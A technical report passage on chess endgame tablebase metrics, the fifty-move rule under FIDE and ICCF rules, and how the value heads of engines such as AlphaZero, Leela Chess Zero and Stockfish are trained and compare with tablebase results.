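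Haworth notes that the right move is 1.Qg5. White leaves the pawn where it is and improves the other pieces first. The next zeroing move comes on ply 99, White's fiftieth move, so DTZ50 is 99. Plain WDL does not distinguish 1.Qg5 from 1.b7 because both moves keep the win if the fifty-move rule is ignored. WDL50 gives a true loss for Black after 1.Qg5 and a blessed loss, which the fifty-move rule turns into a draw, after 1.b7.

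DTM and DTC also ignore the fifty-move rule and, like DTZ, can pick the wrong move. Bourzutschky and colleagues describe a position with a white king on c2 and bishops on e4 and f4 against a black king on a4 and knights on a2 and g6. All three metrics favour 1.Bxg6, but White then needs 54 moves to win the other knight, which allows a draw. The only winning move is 1.Bd6, and DTZ50 is 55. Combining the three metrics would not find this move, since they all favour the same capture.

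### The same position at different clocks

All the percentages above assume a halfmove clock of zero. They are lower bounds for the same positions with a higher clock, because a higher clock can turn a true win into a draw but cannot turn a cursed win into a true one.

By the clock test given earlier (c + DTZ50 ≤ 100, where c is the clock), White wins the queen-and-pawn position if the clock is at 0 or 1 and draws if it is at 2 or more. The Syzygy tables return a true win in all of these cases. Because the tables can round the distance, a win is certain if the clock and the returned distance add up to 99 or less, but a sum of exactly 100 guarantees a win only if the distance has not been rounded.

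The 1,034-ply win shows how a table's assumption of a zero clock can mislead along a single line of play. For the first 933 plies, every position has a DTZ above 100 and counts as a cursed win or blessed loss. After 934 plies, DTZ reaches 100, and the next position counts as a true loss for Black. Neither side has captured anything and there are no pawns to move, so if the players had followed this line, the clock would be at 934 and the game would have ended hundreds of moves earlier. The table value is correct only for a game that starts from the later position.

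In Huntington and Haworth's most extreme five-piece example of a win that survives but takes longer, the mate distance rises from 17 plies to 275 when the clock is at 99. White, to move, has a king on c3 and pawns on e3 and e7, and Black has a king on a2 and a pawn on e2 (8/4P3/8/8/8/2K1P3/k3p3/8).

The 17-ply mate must start with a quiet move, because a pawn move would reset the clock to zero and the remaining 16 plies would finish well before it reached 100. With the clock at 99, any quiet move would bring it to 100 and let Black claim a draw, so White has to move a pawn immediately. The numbers are consistent with 1.e8=Q e1=Q+, which leaves queen and pawn against queen with White to move. The longest mate in that ending from a clock of zero takes 273 plies, and the two promotions bring the total to 275. DTZ50 is 1 in the original position and 99 + 1 = 100, so the clock condition correctly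 gives a win.

The distance to mate can stay constant as the fifty-move clock rises and then jump. Haworth gives a position with a white king on f7 and knights on c4 and e6 against a black king on a8 and pawn on a7. With White to move, the shortest mate takes 17 plies if the clock is between 0 and 90, but 207 plies if it is at 91 or 92. One extra quiet ply earlier in the game can therefore add 190 plies to the shortest win from the same position.

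### Whether the rule belongs to chess

These counts show how often WDL and WDL50 disagree, but not which is the true result. Huntington and Haworth argue that the fifty-move rule is a "rule of play" and not intrinsic to chess, and say that Ruy López introduced it for the convenience of professional coffee-house players. They want the longest wins to become part of the game's culture and records, at least when a computer with tablebases demonstrates them. But they also want to measure the rule's impact, because it cuts short the chess that people and machines actually play.

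Their view has some historical support. Hashemi says the rule is meant to stop a player from continuing indefinitely in a position that cannot be won, and a cursed win is by definition a position that can be won if play continues. The choice of fifty was also not inevitable, since Pietro Carrera preferred 24 moves, La Bourdonnais argued for 60, and a precursor of chess had a limit of 70.

Past changes to a rule aren't enough reason to exclude it from the game, though. Stalemate became a settled draw only in the nineteenth century, and Haworth reports that Magnus Carlsen and Nigel Short have suggested making it a loss. That change would invalidate almost every endgame table, including those that ignore the fifty-move rule. A better reason for treating the two rules differently is that stalemate depends only on the position, whereas the fifty-move rule depends on earlier moves and on a player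 making a claim.

Under FIDE's Laws, a defender who touches a piece in order to move it loses the right to claim a draw on that move, and an incorrect claim gives the opponent two extra minutes. An attacker with a cursed win can still win if the defender does not claim the draw and mate comes before the automatic draw at 150 plies. WDL50 assumes that the defender never misses a claim. It is still the right standard of perfect play for competitive games under FIDE's rules, because the defender can claim the draw.

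Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move, has relaxed the fifty-move rule in endgames with few pieces. Haworth reports that the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) voted in 2013 to award players the theoretical result of positions with up to six pieces, starting in January 2014. ICCF used the Lomonosov DTM tables, which ignore the fifty-move rule. In its guidelines, ICCF (2017) called this the most important difference from FIDE's rules. ICCF (2018) went further and dropped the fifty-move rule once only seven pieces remained, even though the tables used for claims covered six. ICCF (2020) allowed seven-piece claims in all its events from 2020.

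Under the rules that ICCF has applied since 1 January 2026 (ICCF, 2026), a win in the seven-piece tables supersedes the fifty-move rule. The fifty-move rule still applies to positions outside the tables. Suppose White can capture from an eight-piece position into a won seven-piece ending, but only after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Black can claim a draw before the capture. If White reaches the seven-piece position and claims the win before Black claims the draw, White wins.

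The same seven-piece position can therefore have different results in two competitions. In a FIDE game with best play, Black draws the 1,034-ply ending by claiming after 100 plies. In an ICCF game, White can claim the win immediately.

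## What value heads are trained to predict

The value head of a chess network usually learns from game results, and sometimes from another engine's scores. Neither is a tablebase metric, although game results approach WDL50 if the play is good enough. The trained head's output depends on who played the games, which rules ended them, and whether the network received the halfmove clock as input.

### Game results as one number or three

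AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave each finished game a score z of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They trained the value head's single output v to predict z from the positions in the game. The loss for one position was

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

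where p is the policy head's output, π is the share of search visits each move received, and the last term discourages large weights θ. Only the first term involves the result. A position from move 12 and one from move 60 of the same game therefore get the same target, apart from the sign, even if the second is two plies from mate.

The 44 million training games followed slightly different rules from FIDE's. Fifty moves without progress or a third repetition ended the game as a draw automatically, so players did not have to claim it. This matches WDL50, which assumes that the defender never misses a claim. Silver and colleagues also stopped very long games and scored them as draws, a rule that no tablebase includes. The network received both the halfmove clock (the "no-progress count") and the total number of moves played, so it could in principle learn that a won position close to the length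 limit tends to be labelled a draw.

A single number cannot distinguish a dead draw from a position in which either side may win. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program that volunteers train by AlphaZero's method, therefore switched to predicting separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Version 0.21 introduced the change in February 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, and every network since July 2019 has had the new value head.

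Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* illustrates the difference with two drawn games from the final of a computer championship. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, but Leela's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50, with real winning chances for both sides. In the other, Leela's estimated chance of a draw was very high from early on. In an ending that a tablebase lists as drawn, the outputs (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both reduce to v = 0, but only the first predicts a draw.

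Leela's search needs a single number, which *UniMaia* (2026) gives as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. *Chessformer* (2026) keeps the win-draw-loss target in a newer, transformer-based design. Its value head averages the network's final activations over the board, passes the average through a 128-unit layer, and outputs three values that are converted to win, draw and loss probabilities.

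Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) confirm in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that Leela's released Chessformer network learned its values from game outcomes. They then trained it further on games it played without search, using a new target. Counting a draw as half a win, they moved the score of each position towards one minus the network's score for the position after the next move, which is scored from the opponent's side. The retrained value head estimates results under play without search, although the original network learned from games played with search.

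Since version 0.30, Leela has also let users enter the players' ratings, and it makes the probability distribution sharper or wider to suit their expected accuracy before showing it. It reports the win, draw and loss probabilities in whole thousandths, which hides small differences between won positions. A researcher comparing the value head with a tablebase should therefore read the network's output directly, with no rating adjustment.

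### Another engine's score as the target

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks without any self-play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each distinct position for 50 milliseconds. They converted its score s, in hundredths of a pawn, to a win percentage:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208·s))

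The win percentage in Ruoss and colleagues' data is an engine score rescaled with Lichess's standard formula, so it does not depend on who won the game that the position came from. The formula converts a four-pawn lead to 81%, compared with 91% under the conversion quoted at the start of this report. It converts a one-pawn lead to 59%, but Leela Chess Zero's developers say that +1.00 on the scale Leela and Stockfish now share means a 50% chance of winning.

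Stockfish gives no score in pawns when it reports a forced mate, so Ruoss and colleagues recorded 100% whatever the length of the mate. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the bin. The top bin starts at about 99.2%, so mate in one, mate in twenty and any score above roughly 13 pawns all have the same target. Distance to mate can still affect the labels indirectly, because Stockfish is more likely to find a short mate than a long one in 50 milliseconds.

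These networks take as input a position in standard text notation, which includes the halfmove clock but no earlier positions. They can therefore learn about the fifty-move rule but cannot detect a third repetition. They output a probability for each bin, and the spread across bins represents uncertainty about Stockfish's score, not the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

Stockfish 16 uses a small network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) to evaluate the positions its search reaches. According to Ruoss and colleagues, this network was trained to predict the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish version that relied on human chess heuristics. They do not list the network's inputs, so finding out whether they include the clock requires checking Stockfish's code. Stockfish's final score is a poor substitute for the network's output because it also reflects the search.

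### Adding the length of the game

Some networks also predict how long the game will last. Leela Chess Zero added a moves-left head in v0.25, released in April 2020 (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*). According to the release notes quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, the training records needed a new format to store this information.

In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) trained their network AlphaVile on more than a million games by human players rated above 2200. Its value head predicts the number of plies left in the game as well as the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and the training loss includes the squared error of the plies-left prediction. The new value head increased playing strength by about 33 Elo points.

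*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) describes a network of 6.32 million parameters trained by self-play for two and a half days on eight graphics cards. The network also has a win-draw-loss head and an output for the remaining game length, but Braun uses the length output only to shape the shared layers during training and removes it before play. The playing version's activations may still contain information that the length target encouraged.

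| System | Target of the value output | Length output | Clock in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | self-play result, one number | none | yes |
| Leela Chess Zero before July 2019 | self-play result, one number | none | yes, following AlphaZero |
| Leela Chess Zero now | self-play result, three probabilities | yes, since 2020 | yes, following AlphaZero |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Stockfish 16 score as a win percentage | none | yes |
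| Stockfish 16's NNUE | evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | none | not given by Ruoss and colleagues |
| AlphaVile | result of a human game, three probabilities | yes | yes |
| Braun | self-play result, softened with distance | in training only | yes, capped at 100 |

### What a perfectly trained head outputs

Networks with three probabilities normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the result that occurred. Take one input x and suppose that it appears many times in the training data, followed by wins, draws and losses in proportions p_W, p_D and p_L. If the head outputs q_W, q_D and q_L, the average loss is

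L(q) = −(p_W log q_W + p_D log q_D + p_L log q_L) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the results, which the network cannot change. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p. The best possible output is therefore the proportion of each result that follows that input in the kind of play that produced the data.

AlphaZero's squared error is lowest when v equals E[z|x], the average result after input x, which is p_W − p_L. This is because, for a given x, the average of (z − v)² equals the variance of z plus (E[z|x] − v)², and only the second term depends on v. In practice, a network sees most positions once or never and has to generalise from similar ones, so it only approximates these values.

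The head's output equals a tablebase result only if both players always preserve the value of the position, the training games end only under the standard rules, and earlier repetitions do not affect the result. Every game from the same position and clock then has the same result, so the proportions of wins, draws and losses are each 0 or 1, and the head gives the exact result at that clock. With the clock at zero, this result matches WDL50, except that cursed wins and blessed losses are not distinguished from draws, because the training games end in a draw in both cases.

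Without the clock in the input, perfect play is not enough. The best output becomes an average over the clock values c that occurred with the position in training:

q_W = Σ_c P(c | position) × P(win | position, c)

In the queen-and-pawn position with 1.Qg5, for example, White wins if the clock is at 0 or 1 and draws if it is higher. Suppose the clock is at 0 or 1 in 30% of the position's appearances in the data. A perfectly trained head that doesn't receive the clock as input then gives White a 30% chance of winning, even though the result was certain in each game. A different set of openings or a different playing style would change that percentage.

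A network that receives the clock as an input may not learn to use it, because some combinations of position and clock may be rare in the training data. Dietrich Kappe trained a network, Ender, on endgames alone. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?* (carldaman), he reports that the most useful change was to give 10% of the starting positions a random clock value from 0 to 99. Evaluations of drawn endings then moved closer to zero, for example to 0.2 instead of 2.5. He gives no systematic measurements, but his report is a reason to check that a network's training data included high clock values before testing the network on them.

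### Why evaluations can follow the distance to mate

Training games are not perfect, and this alone can produce a correlation between the value head's output and DTM. A toy model shows how. Assume that the winning side throws away the win with probability ε on each move, that the game is then drawn, and that the defender never gives the win back. If the win takes m moves, the probability of winning is

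P(win) = (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.5%, a 10-move win succeeds 95% of the time and a 50-move win 78%. Both positions are +1 in WDL, and both are +2 in WDL50 if each phase stays within the fifty-move limit. A perfectly trained value head would still rate the shorter win higher, even though its training never used mate distances.

The gap looks larger in the evaluations players see on screen. Version 0.25 of Leela converted its value v to hundredths of a pawn with the formula 90 × tan(1.5637541897·v). In the toy model, the 10-move win would appear as an advantage of nearly 11 pawns and the 50-move win as about 2.4.

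In the training games described by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero could turn a win into a draw by chance because it chose each move with a probability proportional to its search visits, with 800 simulations per move. In a won position, a drawing move that received 8 of 800 visits would be played 1% of the time. If each of 50 moves carried that risk, the chance of winning would fall to about 61%. Miłosz and colleagues describe a version that samples moves only in the opening and then always plays the most visited one, which would make endgame errors rarer.

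Leela Chess Zero's training target has also changed over time, because its developers adjusted how much randomness the training games contained and added a "deblunder" step that corrects for mistakes caused by deliberately random moves. Less randomness lowers ε, which weakens the link between evaluation and distance. Two Leela networks can give the same ending different probabilities only because their training games contained different numbers of mistakes.

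In the toy model, the correlation between the value output and DTM can also fail, for two reasons. First, m is the number of moves that the players in the training data need, which may be far more than the shortest mate requires. Second, the error rate ε varies between endings. A hard 10-move win with ε = 2% succeeds 82% of the time, while an easy 50-move win with ε = 0.1% succeeds 95% of the time, so the longer win gets the higher evaluation. A correlation across many endings could therefore come partly from difficulty or the amount of material, so a comparison within one ending is more informative.

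In Braun's network, the link to distance is partly deliberate. Many of the training games were approaching the 250-ply limit, so he softened the target to favour quicker wins. With k plies left in the game, the target is

0.998^k × (actual result) + (1 − 0.998^k) × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

A win gets a target of about 0.987 when 10 plies remain and 0.879 when 100 remain. The target would decline this way even if neither player made a mistake. Braun also makes the search discount future values by 1% per ply, and the search's own evaluation eventually supplies up to 10% of the training target. He did not establish whether either discount helps. A fall in this network's evaluation as DTM rises would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned anything about mate distances beyond what it was trained to predict.

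Games that are stopped at the length limit also need a training target. Braun runs a full search from the last position and gets a value v between −1 and 1. He assigns |v| to a win or a loss, depending on the sign, and divides the remaining 1 − |v| equally among the three results. A value of 0.7 becomes an 80% chance of a win, 10% of a draw and 10% of a loss. AlphaZero would have scored the same game as a draw. Two networks with similar value heads can therefore learn to evaluate long wins differently if their developers handled the length limit differently.

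### Tablebase rescoring

In 2018 Leela's developers tried to improve the value head by correcting the results of training games with endgame tables. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* describes the method, which they applied to a training run called test30:

1. Volunteers' computers play complete self-play games without tablebases and send them to the server.
2. The server goes through each game until it finds a position with five or fewer pieces in which the last move was a capture or a pawn move and neither side can castle. The developers call this a WDL entry.
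3. It looks up the position and gives the table's result to every earlier position in the game.
4. It continues to the next WDL entry and gives that entry's result to the positions since the previous one.

The conditions in the second step match the limits of the Syzygy tables, which assume a fifty-move clock of zero and exclude positions with castling rights. The server therefore never has to adjust a table value for the clock.

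Suppose a capture on ply 90 leaves a five-piece ending that is won for White. White makes a mistake on ply 99, and another capture on ply 110 leaves a drawn four-piece ending. The game ends in a draw on ply 140. Every position originally has the label "draw". Rescoring changes the positions before ply 90 to "win for White". The positions between plies 90 and 110 take the result of the second entry, a draw. Those after ply 110 keep the result of the game because no later entry replaces it.

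The positions from ply 91 to ply 98 are still won for White, so their new label is wrong. The server looks up only the WDL entries, so a mistake between two entries affects the label of every position since the earlier one. Rescoring therefore removes the effect of mistakes made after a position's next entry but keeps the effect of mistakes made before it.

With rescoring, the chance of a win label in the toy model becomes (1 − ε)^k instead of (1 − ε)^m, where k is the number of moves White needs to reach the next WDL entry. If a five-piece ending is five moves from the next capture and 50 moves from mate, and ε = 0.5%, the probability of a win label rises from 78% to about 98%. In endings small enough for the tables, the value head of a rescored network should therefore follow the distance to zeroing more closely than the distance to mate. This is a prediction of the toy model, not a measured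 result, but it is a reason to test Leela's networks against both distances.

*TB Rescoring* does not specify whether the server labels a cursed win as a win or a draw. Suppose that in the queen-and-pawn position White plays 1.b7 instead of the winning 1.Qg5. The push leads to a cursed win, which is a win under plain WDL but a draw under the fifty-move rule. If the server uses plain WDL, it labels the position before the push a win, which happens to be its true value. If it uses WDL50, it labels that position a draw, which reflects White's mistake but not the position's value. With a limit of five pieces, the choice rarely matters outside endings with two minor pieces on one side.

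The 2018 method uses neither DTZ nor DTM. The later rescoring program requires Syzygy files, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021). Those files hold no mate distances, so using DTM would require different tables. To find out how a particular network's labels treat cursed wins, one can check the code of the rescorer version that processed its training games. The same question can arise for NNUE networks, because the program can also convert Leela's games into training data for them.

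Users soon reported a side effect in the forum thread. One of them, carldaman, complained that a recent Leela network played aimlessly with a queen against a bare king and took as long as possible to win. Another, nabildanial, blamed test30's rescoring. He wrote that the networks shuffled their pieces until the fifty-move limit drew near, but still converted such endings better than networks from earlier runs at the same stage. Both are forum reports without game statistics.

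A plausible explanation is that when almost every position in a won ending is labelled "win", slow and quick routes get nearly equal evaluations. The search then barely favours the quick route until the fifty-move draw is close enough for it to find. However, in an ending with a queen against a bare king, there are no pawns and the winner has nothing left to capture. No later WDL entry can occur, so rescoring leaves the labels in that ending unchanged. Rescoring could affect play there only indirectly, for example if the network generalised from the flatter evaluations of other endings.

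The comparison with earlier runs doesn't isolate the effect of rescoring either, because Leela's developers also changed how test30 started its first network and how quickly it learned. Attributing the shuffling to rescoring would require two runs that differed only in the labels.

### What the moves-left head learns

The moves-left head addresses the same weakness more directly. *UniMaia* explains that when many continuations have similar values, the search can play aimlessly in won or lost positions. Predicting the number of moves left lets the search prefer shorter wins and longer losses. Leela Chess Zero's developers also hoped that using this prediction in training games would teach later networks to shuffle less, even when their search ignored the prediction. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson writes that the head reduces Leela's "trolling" in endgames but does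 not seem to make it stronger.

Its target is the number of plies left in the actual game, which is neither DTM nor DTZ. With a squared-error loss, as in AlphaVile, the best prediction is the average remaining length over all games that continue from the same input. If half of these games end in mate after 20 plies and the other half end in a draw after 120, the best prediction is 70 plies, even though no game has that length left. If the position is a forced win, its DTM may be well below 20.

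Drawn positions also have a remaining length, but DTM and DTZ assign them no distance. A draw may end soon through repetition or continue until the fifty-move rule stops it. A moves-left prediction of 60 plies could therefore mean a long win or a draw that both players will let continue, and only the value head can help distinguish the two.

Unlike DTZ, the moves-left target does not restart after a capture. In the queen-sacrifice position, DTZ ranks 1.Qd8+ above 1.Kb6, but about 168 plies remain after 1.Qd8+ and two after 1.Kb6. A moves-left head trained on competent games would rank 1.Kb6 higher, as DTM does.

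In the longest endings, the fifty-move rule makes the moves-left head's target differ from DTM. In the seven-piece ending that needs 1,034 plies to force a decisive capture, a training game with no capture ends in a draw after 100 plies. The head then learns a length of at most 100 plies from the ending's first position, whereas DTM is above 1,000.

A game's recorded length also depends on how it ends. In *Lc0 Game Length*, the user yurikvelo points out that a game played until mate has a very different length from one adjudicated earlier, for instance when the evaluation reaches five pawns. Human players often resign long before mate, so AlphaVile's human games may give a remaining length of one or two plies to a position that is 40 plies from mate. Braun omits the length loss for games that reach the length limit, because their remaining length is unknown. This avoids a false target but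 also removes the slowest games from the length data, which should make the predicted lengths of difficult wins too short.

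## Value outputs compared with tablebase results

Most published comparisons of chess networks with tablebases score the moves a program chooses, and few report the value head's outputs. A program can choose the right move despite a badly wrong evaluation, so move scores are only indirect evidence about the value head. The scores also depend on the metric, because a move that keeps the win may still delay mate by more than a hundred plies.

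### Moves scored by result

The largest of these tests come from the University of Alberta. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) took all distinct legal positions from nine endings with three or four pieces, and kept the won and drawn ones in which at least one move would worsen the result. They had Leela 0.27 choose one move in each position. They then used the Gaviota tables, which store DTM, to identify mistakes, meaning moves that turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

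They tested two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received 60 updates since its random start and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one, rated 3062, was the run's best up to May 2021. Each network played first from its policy head alone and then with a search. Each simulation in the search typically adds one position, which the value head evaluates. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis with the same title, gives the full counts of mistakes:

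| Ending | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations | Strong network, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
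| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across the four-piece endings, the weak network's policy errs in 10% of positions and the strong network's in 0.23%. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network errs in about one position in 230,000. Both works give separate error rates for wins and draws, but some of these rates are inconsistent with the mistake counts. For pawn v queen, both rates are below 0.003%, although the 6,132 mistakes amount to 0.14% of the positions.

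The thesis adds a five-piece ending, queen and rook versus queen. Haque drew a random 1% sample, which left 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws after the same filtering. Without search, the strong network erred in 1.14% of the wins and 5.19% of the draws. With 400 simulations, the rates fell to 0.04% and 0.30%, and with 1,600 they fell to 0.01% and 0.11%.

The fifty-move rule could not have changed the error counts for three or four pieces, but queen and rook v queen contains some cursed wins, which the rule turns into draws. These make up at most 0.14% of the attacker's wins, which is small compared with the raw network's error rate but could exceed the 0.04% error rate that remains after a short search. If the labels ignored the rule, some of the remaining "mistakes" may therefore not have changed the result under FIDE's Laws.

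Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela 0.29 with Stockfish 15.1 on 17 endings, using Syzygy results with the halfmove clock set to zero. They tested three- and four-piece endings in full and a 1% sample of six five-piece endings in which Black has only a pawn. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of the wins and 1.67% of the draws, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Bishop and knight v pawn was the hardest of the five-piece endings for both programs, with Stockfish erring in 4.3% of the wins and Leela in 3.4%.

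These figures are weaker evidence about the networks than they seem. Stockfish has no policy head, and the paper does not explain how its network alone selected a move. Sadmine and colleagues also set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest available for Stockfish. Such settings usually weaken play on purpose, which could account for some of the mistakes. Their Leela made 9,150 mistakes in rook v rook, where Haque's strong network made 252 in a similar number of positions. They also divided the positions only into wins and draws, so it is unclear which group contains the cursed wins, which Syzygy distinguishes from true wins.

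Both studies describe networks from 2023 or earlier, and Leela has since moved to transformers. The error rates are best treated as historical results, but the choice of metric raises the same problems for newer networks.

### What a distance metric would have added

The Alberta studies treat all winning moves alike. The strong network made no mistakes in rook v bare king, but this does not show that it can give mate. White keeps the win with any move that avoids stalemate and does not lose the rook, and could make such moves forever without giving mate. The aimless queen endings that carldaman complained about would also get a perfect score until the fifty-move limit. Haque and colleagues left it to future work to measure how often Leela keeps the win but increases the distance to mate.

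*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks whose weights are calculated directly instead of trained. For rook v bare king, one network ranks moves by positional rules of thumb. It mates one strong defender from 61.79% of the positions, but an exhaustive check found that it forces mate against every defence from only 8.66%. The corresponding figures for queen v bare king are 54.41% and 29.16%. A second version reads out the exact distance to mate, and in the rook ending it mates from every position within 16 moves. These results show that the score for an ending depends heavily on whether the test requires mate and against which defenders, though the percentages do not carry over to Leela because these networks are hand-built.

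An older experiment, which Haque describes, measured distance. Lassabe and colleagues (2006) evolved a program for rook against bare king and had it play 17 endings against a perfect defender. It won all 17, a perfect score by result, but took 11 moves on average when 9 would have been enough.

Haque and colleagues used DTM in one part of their analysis to sort positions by difficulty. Their "decision depth" is the DTM of a won position or, for a drawn position, the longest DTM that follows any losing move. Without search, the strong network's errors were most frequent at depths with few positions, even shallow ones, rather than simply rising with depth. One explanation is that the network's training games contained few such positions, but nobody counted them, and the number at each depth may differ from the number in the tablebase.

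With 400 simulations, however, errors remained mainly at large depths. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk on the same experiments, Haque, Husna and colleagues put the threshold at about 35 plies. This is consistent with how search works, since it can reach a short mate. The distance to the next capture or promotion might predict the errors better, because the search only needs to reach a simpler ending that the network evaluates correctly. The thesis stored DTZ for every position but did not group the errors by it.

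Sadmine and colleagues recorded whether White was attacking Black's last pawn, which gives a rough indication of DTZ because DTZ is 1 if White can take the pawn and keep the win. In rook v pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 29% of the positions that Leela played correctly but in only 3% of its mistakes, so Leela seems to do better when a capture is close. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern in queen and rook v pawn, where the pawn was under attack in 87% of its mistakes and 58% of its correct moves. Positions with a short DTZ were therefore not always easy. They conclude that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the pawn is under attack, but this is true only as a share of each engine's mistakes. In queen and rook v pawn, their percentages imply about 5,400 such mistakes by Leela and 2,100 by Stockfish.

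### Values after right and wrong moves

The improvement from search is partly evidence about the value head. Leela's search averages the value outputs of the positions it reaches after each move, and as the number of simulations grows, this average outweighs the policy. Since the search corrects thousands of policy errors, the values it averages must be mostly useful, although some corrections may come from mates and stalemates it finds directly.

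Search can also replace a correct policy move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 of the 20.6 million four-piece positions, and 27 of the 830,716 in the five-piece sample, in which the policy was right but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. In one of the 27, White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1 against a king on a8 and a queen on f5. The policy picks a winning rook move, but a drawing king move overtakes it after 36 simulations. The search does not settle on a winning move again until after simulation 80,187.

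Haque and colleagues report the value head's outputs for four positions that the policy or the search got wrong, but they did not measure its accuracy across an ending. The player to move can win all four positions. The values are on a scale from −1 to 1, from that player's viewpoint.

| Ending | DTM | Value after a winning move | Value after the drawing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 5 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
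| Queen v queen | 23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pawn v pawn | 33 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Pawn v rook | 59 | 0.85 or 0.39 | 0.91 |

Under WDL or WDL50, every value in the third column should be 1 and every value in the fourth should be 0. In the first row, the value is only 0.35 although mate is four plies away. In the last row, the highest value is for a draw. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7 against a king on a5 and a rook on b4, and Leela plays 1.Kc3. Black draws with 1...Rb6, because 2.c8=Q Rc6+ forces White either to lose the queen or to take the rook, which is stalemate. The values don't follow DTM either, since the longest win has the highest value. These four positions were chosen because something went wrong, so they don't show the typical error.

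The pawn v pawn position also shows a value changing along a single line of play. The value is 0.11 after the winning move. Both pawns then promote, and White gives a series of checks, the last of which will win Black's queen. After that check, the value is above 0.99. Both mate and the decisive capture are closer by then, so this line fits DTM and DTZ equally well.

Search does not always correct a wrong value. Haque, Husna and colleagues give an example from Go in which an exact solver had proved a win for the player to move. KataGo, a Go program modelled on AlphaZero, estimated the winning chance at 30–34% and still had not found the only winning move after searching 200,000 nodes.

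### The value of the network's own play

A low value for a won position is not necessarily an error if the head estimates the result of play between imperfect players. The training target suggests this reading, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report a relevant measurement in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They tested a Leela transformer without search on tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with one clearly best line. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call forgotten, the correct first move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They compare these with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

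If V(s) is the value of position s under the network's own play, and π(m|s) is the probability that the policy gives to move m, then

V(s) = Σ_m π(m|s) · V(s after m)

Under perfect play, the maximum over the moves replaces the weighted average. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side from the network's own outputs and compared it with the value head's direct output.

| Mean win probability | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
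|---|---|---|
| Value head at the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average over the network's own move choices | 23.0% | 70.4% |
| Value head after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

On forgotten puzzles, the value head's direct output is within 1.4 percentage points of the average win probability it gives after each move, weighted by the network's policy. A head that estimated perfect play, and was consistent with its own evaluations one ply later, would give at least 75.6%. The policy gives the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and that move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points in the average. Most of the rest comes from drawn or nearly drawn moves after which the head still gives some probability of winning.

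The match is not exact. On solved puzzles, the head's win probability is 7.4 points below the average over its moves. Its draw probability is above the corresponding average, by 6.2 points on forgotten puzzles and 8.0 on solved ones. Two means can also agree even if the values for individual positions do not.

The policy and value heads could also agree because of their shared layers. If these layers do not encode a sacrifice clearly, the policy head gives the move a low probability and the value head gives the position a low value. A value head that estimated the result under perfect play but failed to detect the same tactics could produce similar numbers.

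"Own play" here means the play of the raw policy, which is weaker than the search-guided play that supplied the head's training labels. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Multiplying this by the 75.6% win probability after that move suggests a value of roughly 70% under search-guided play, far above 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues think such positions probably never occurred in training, so the network had to generalise from others.

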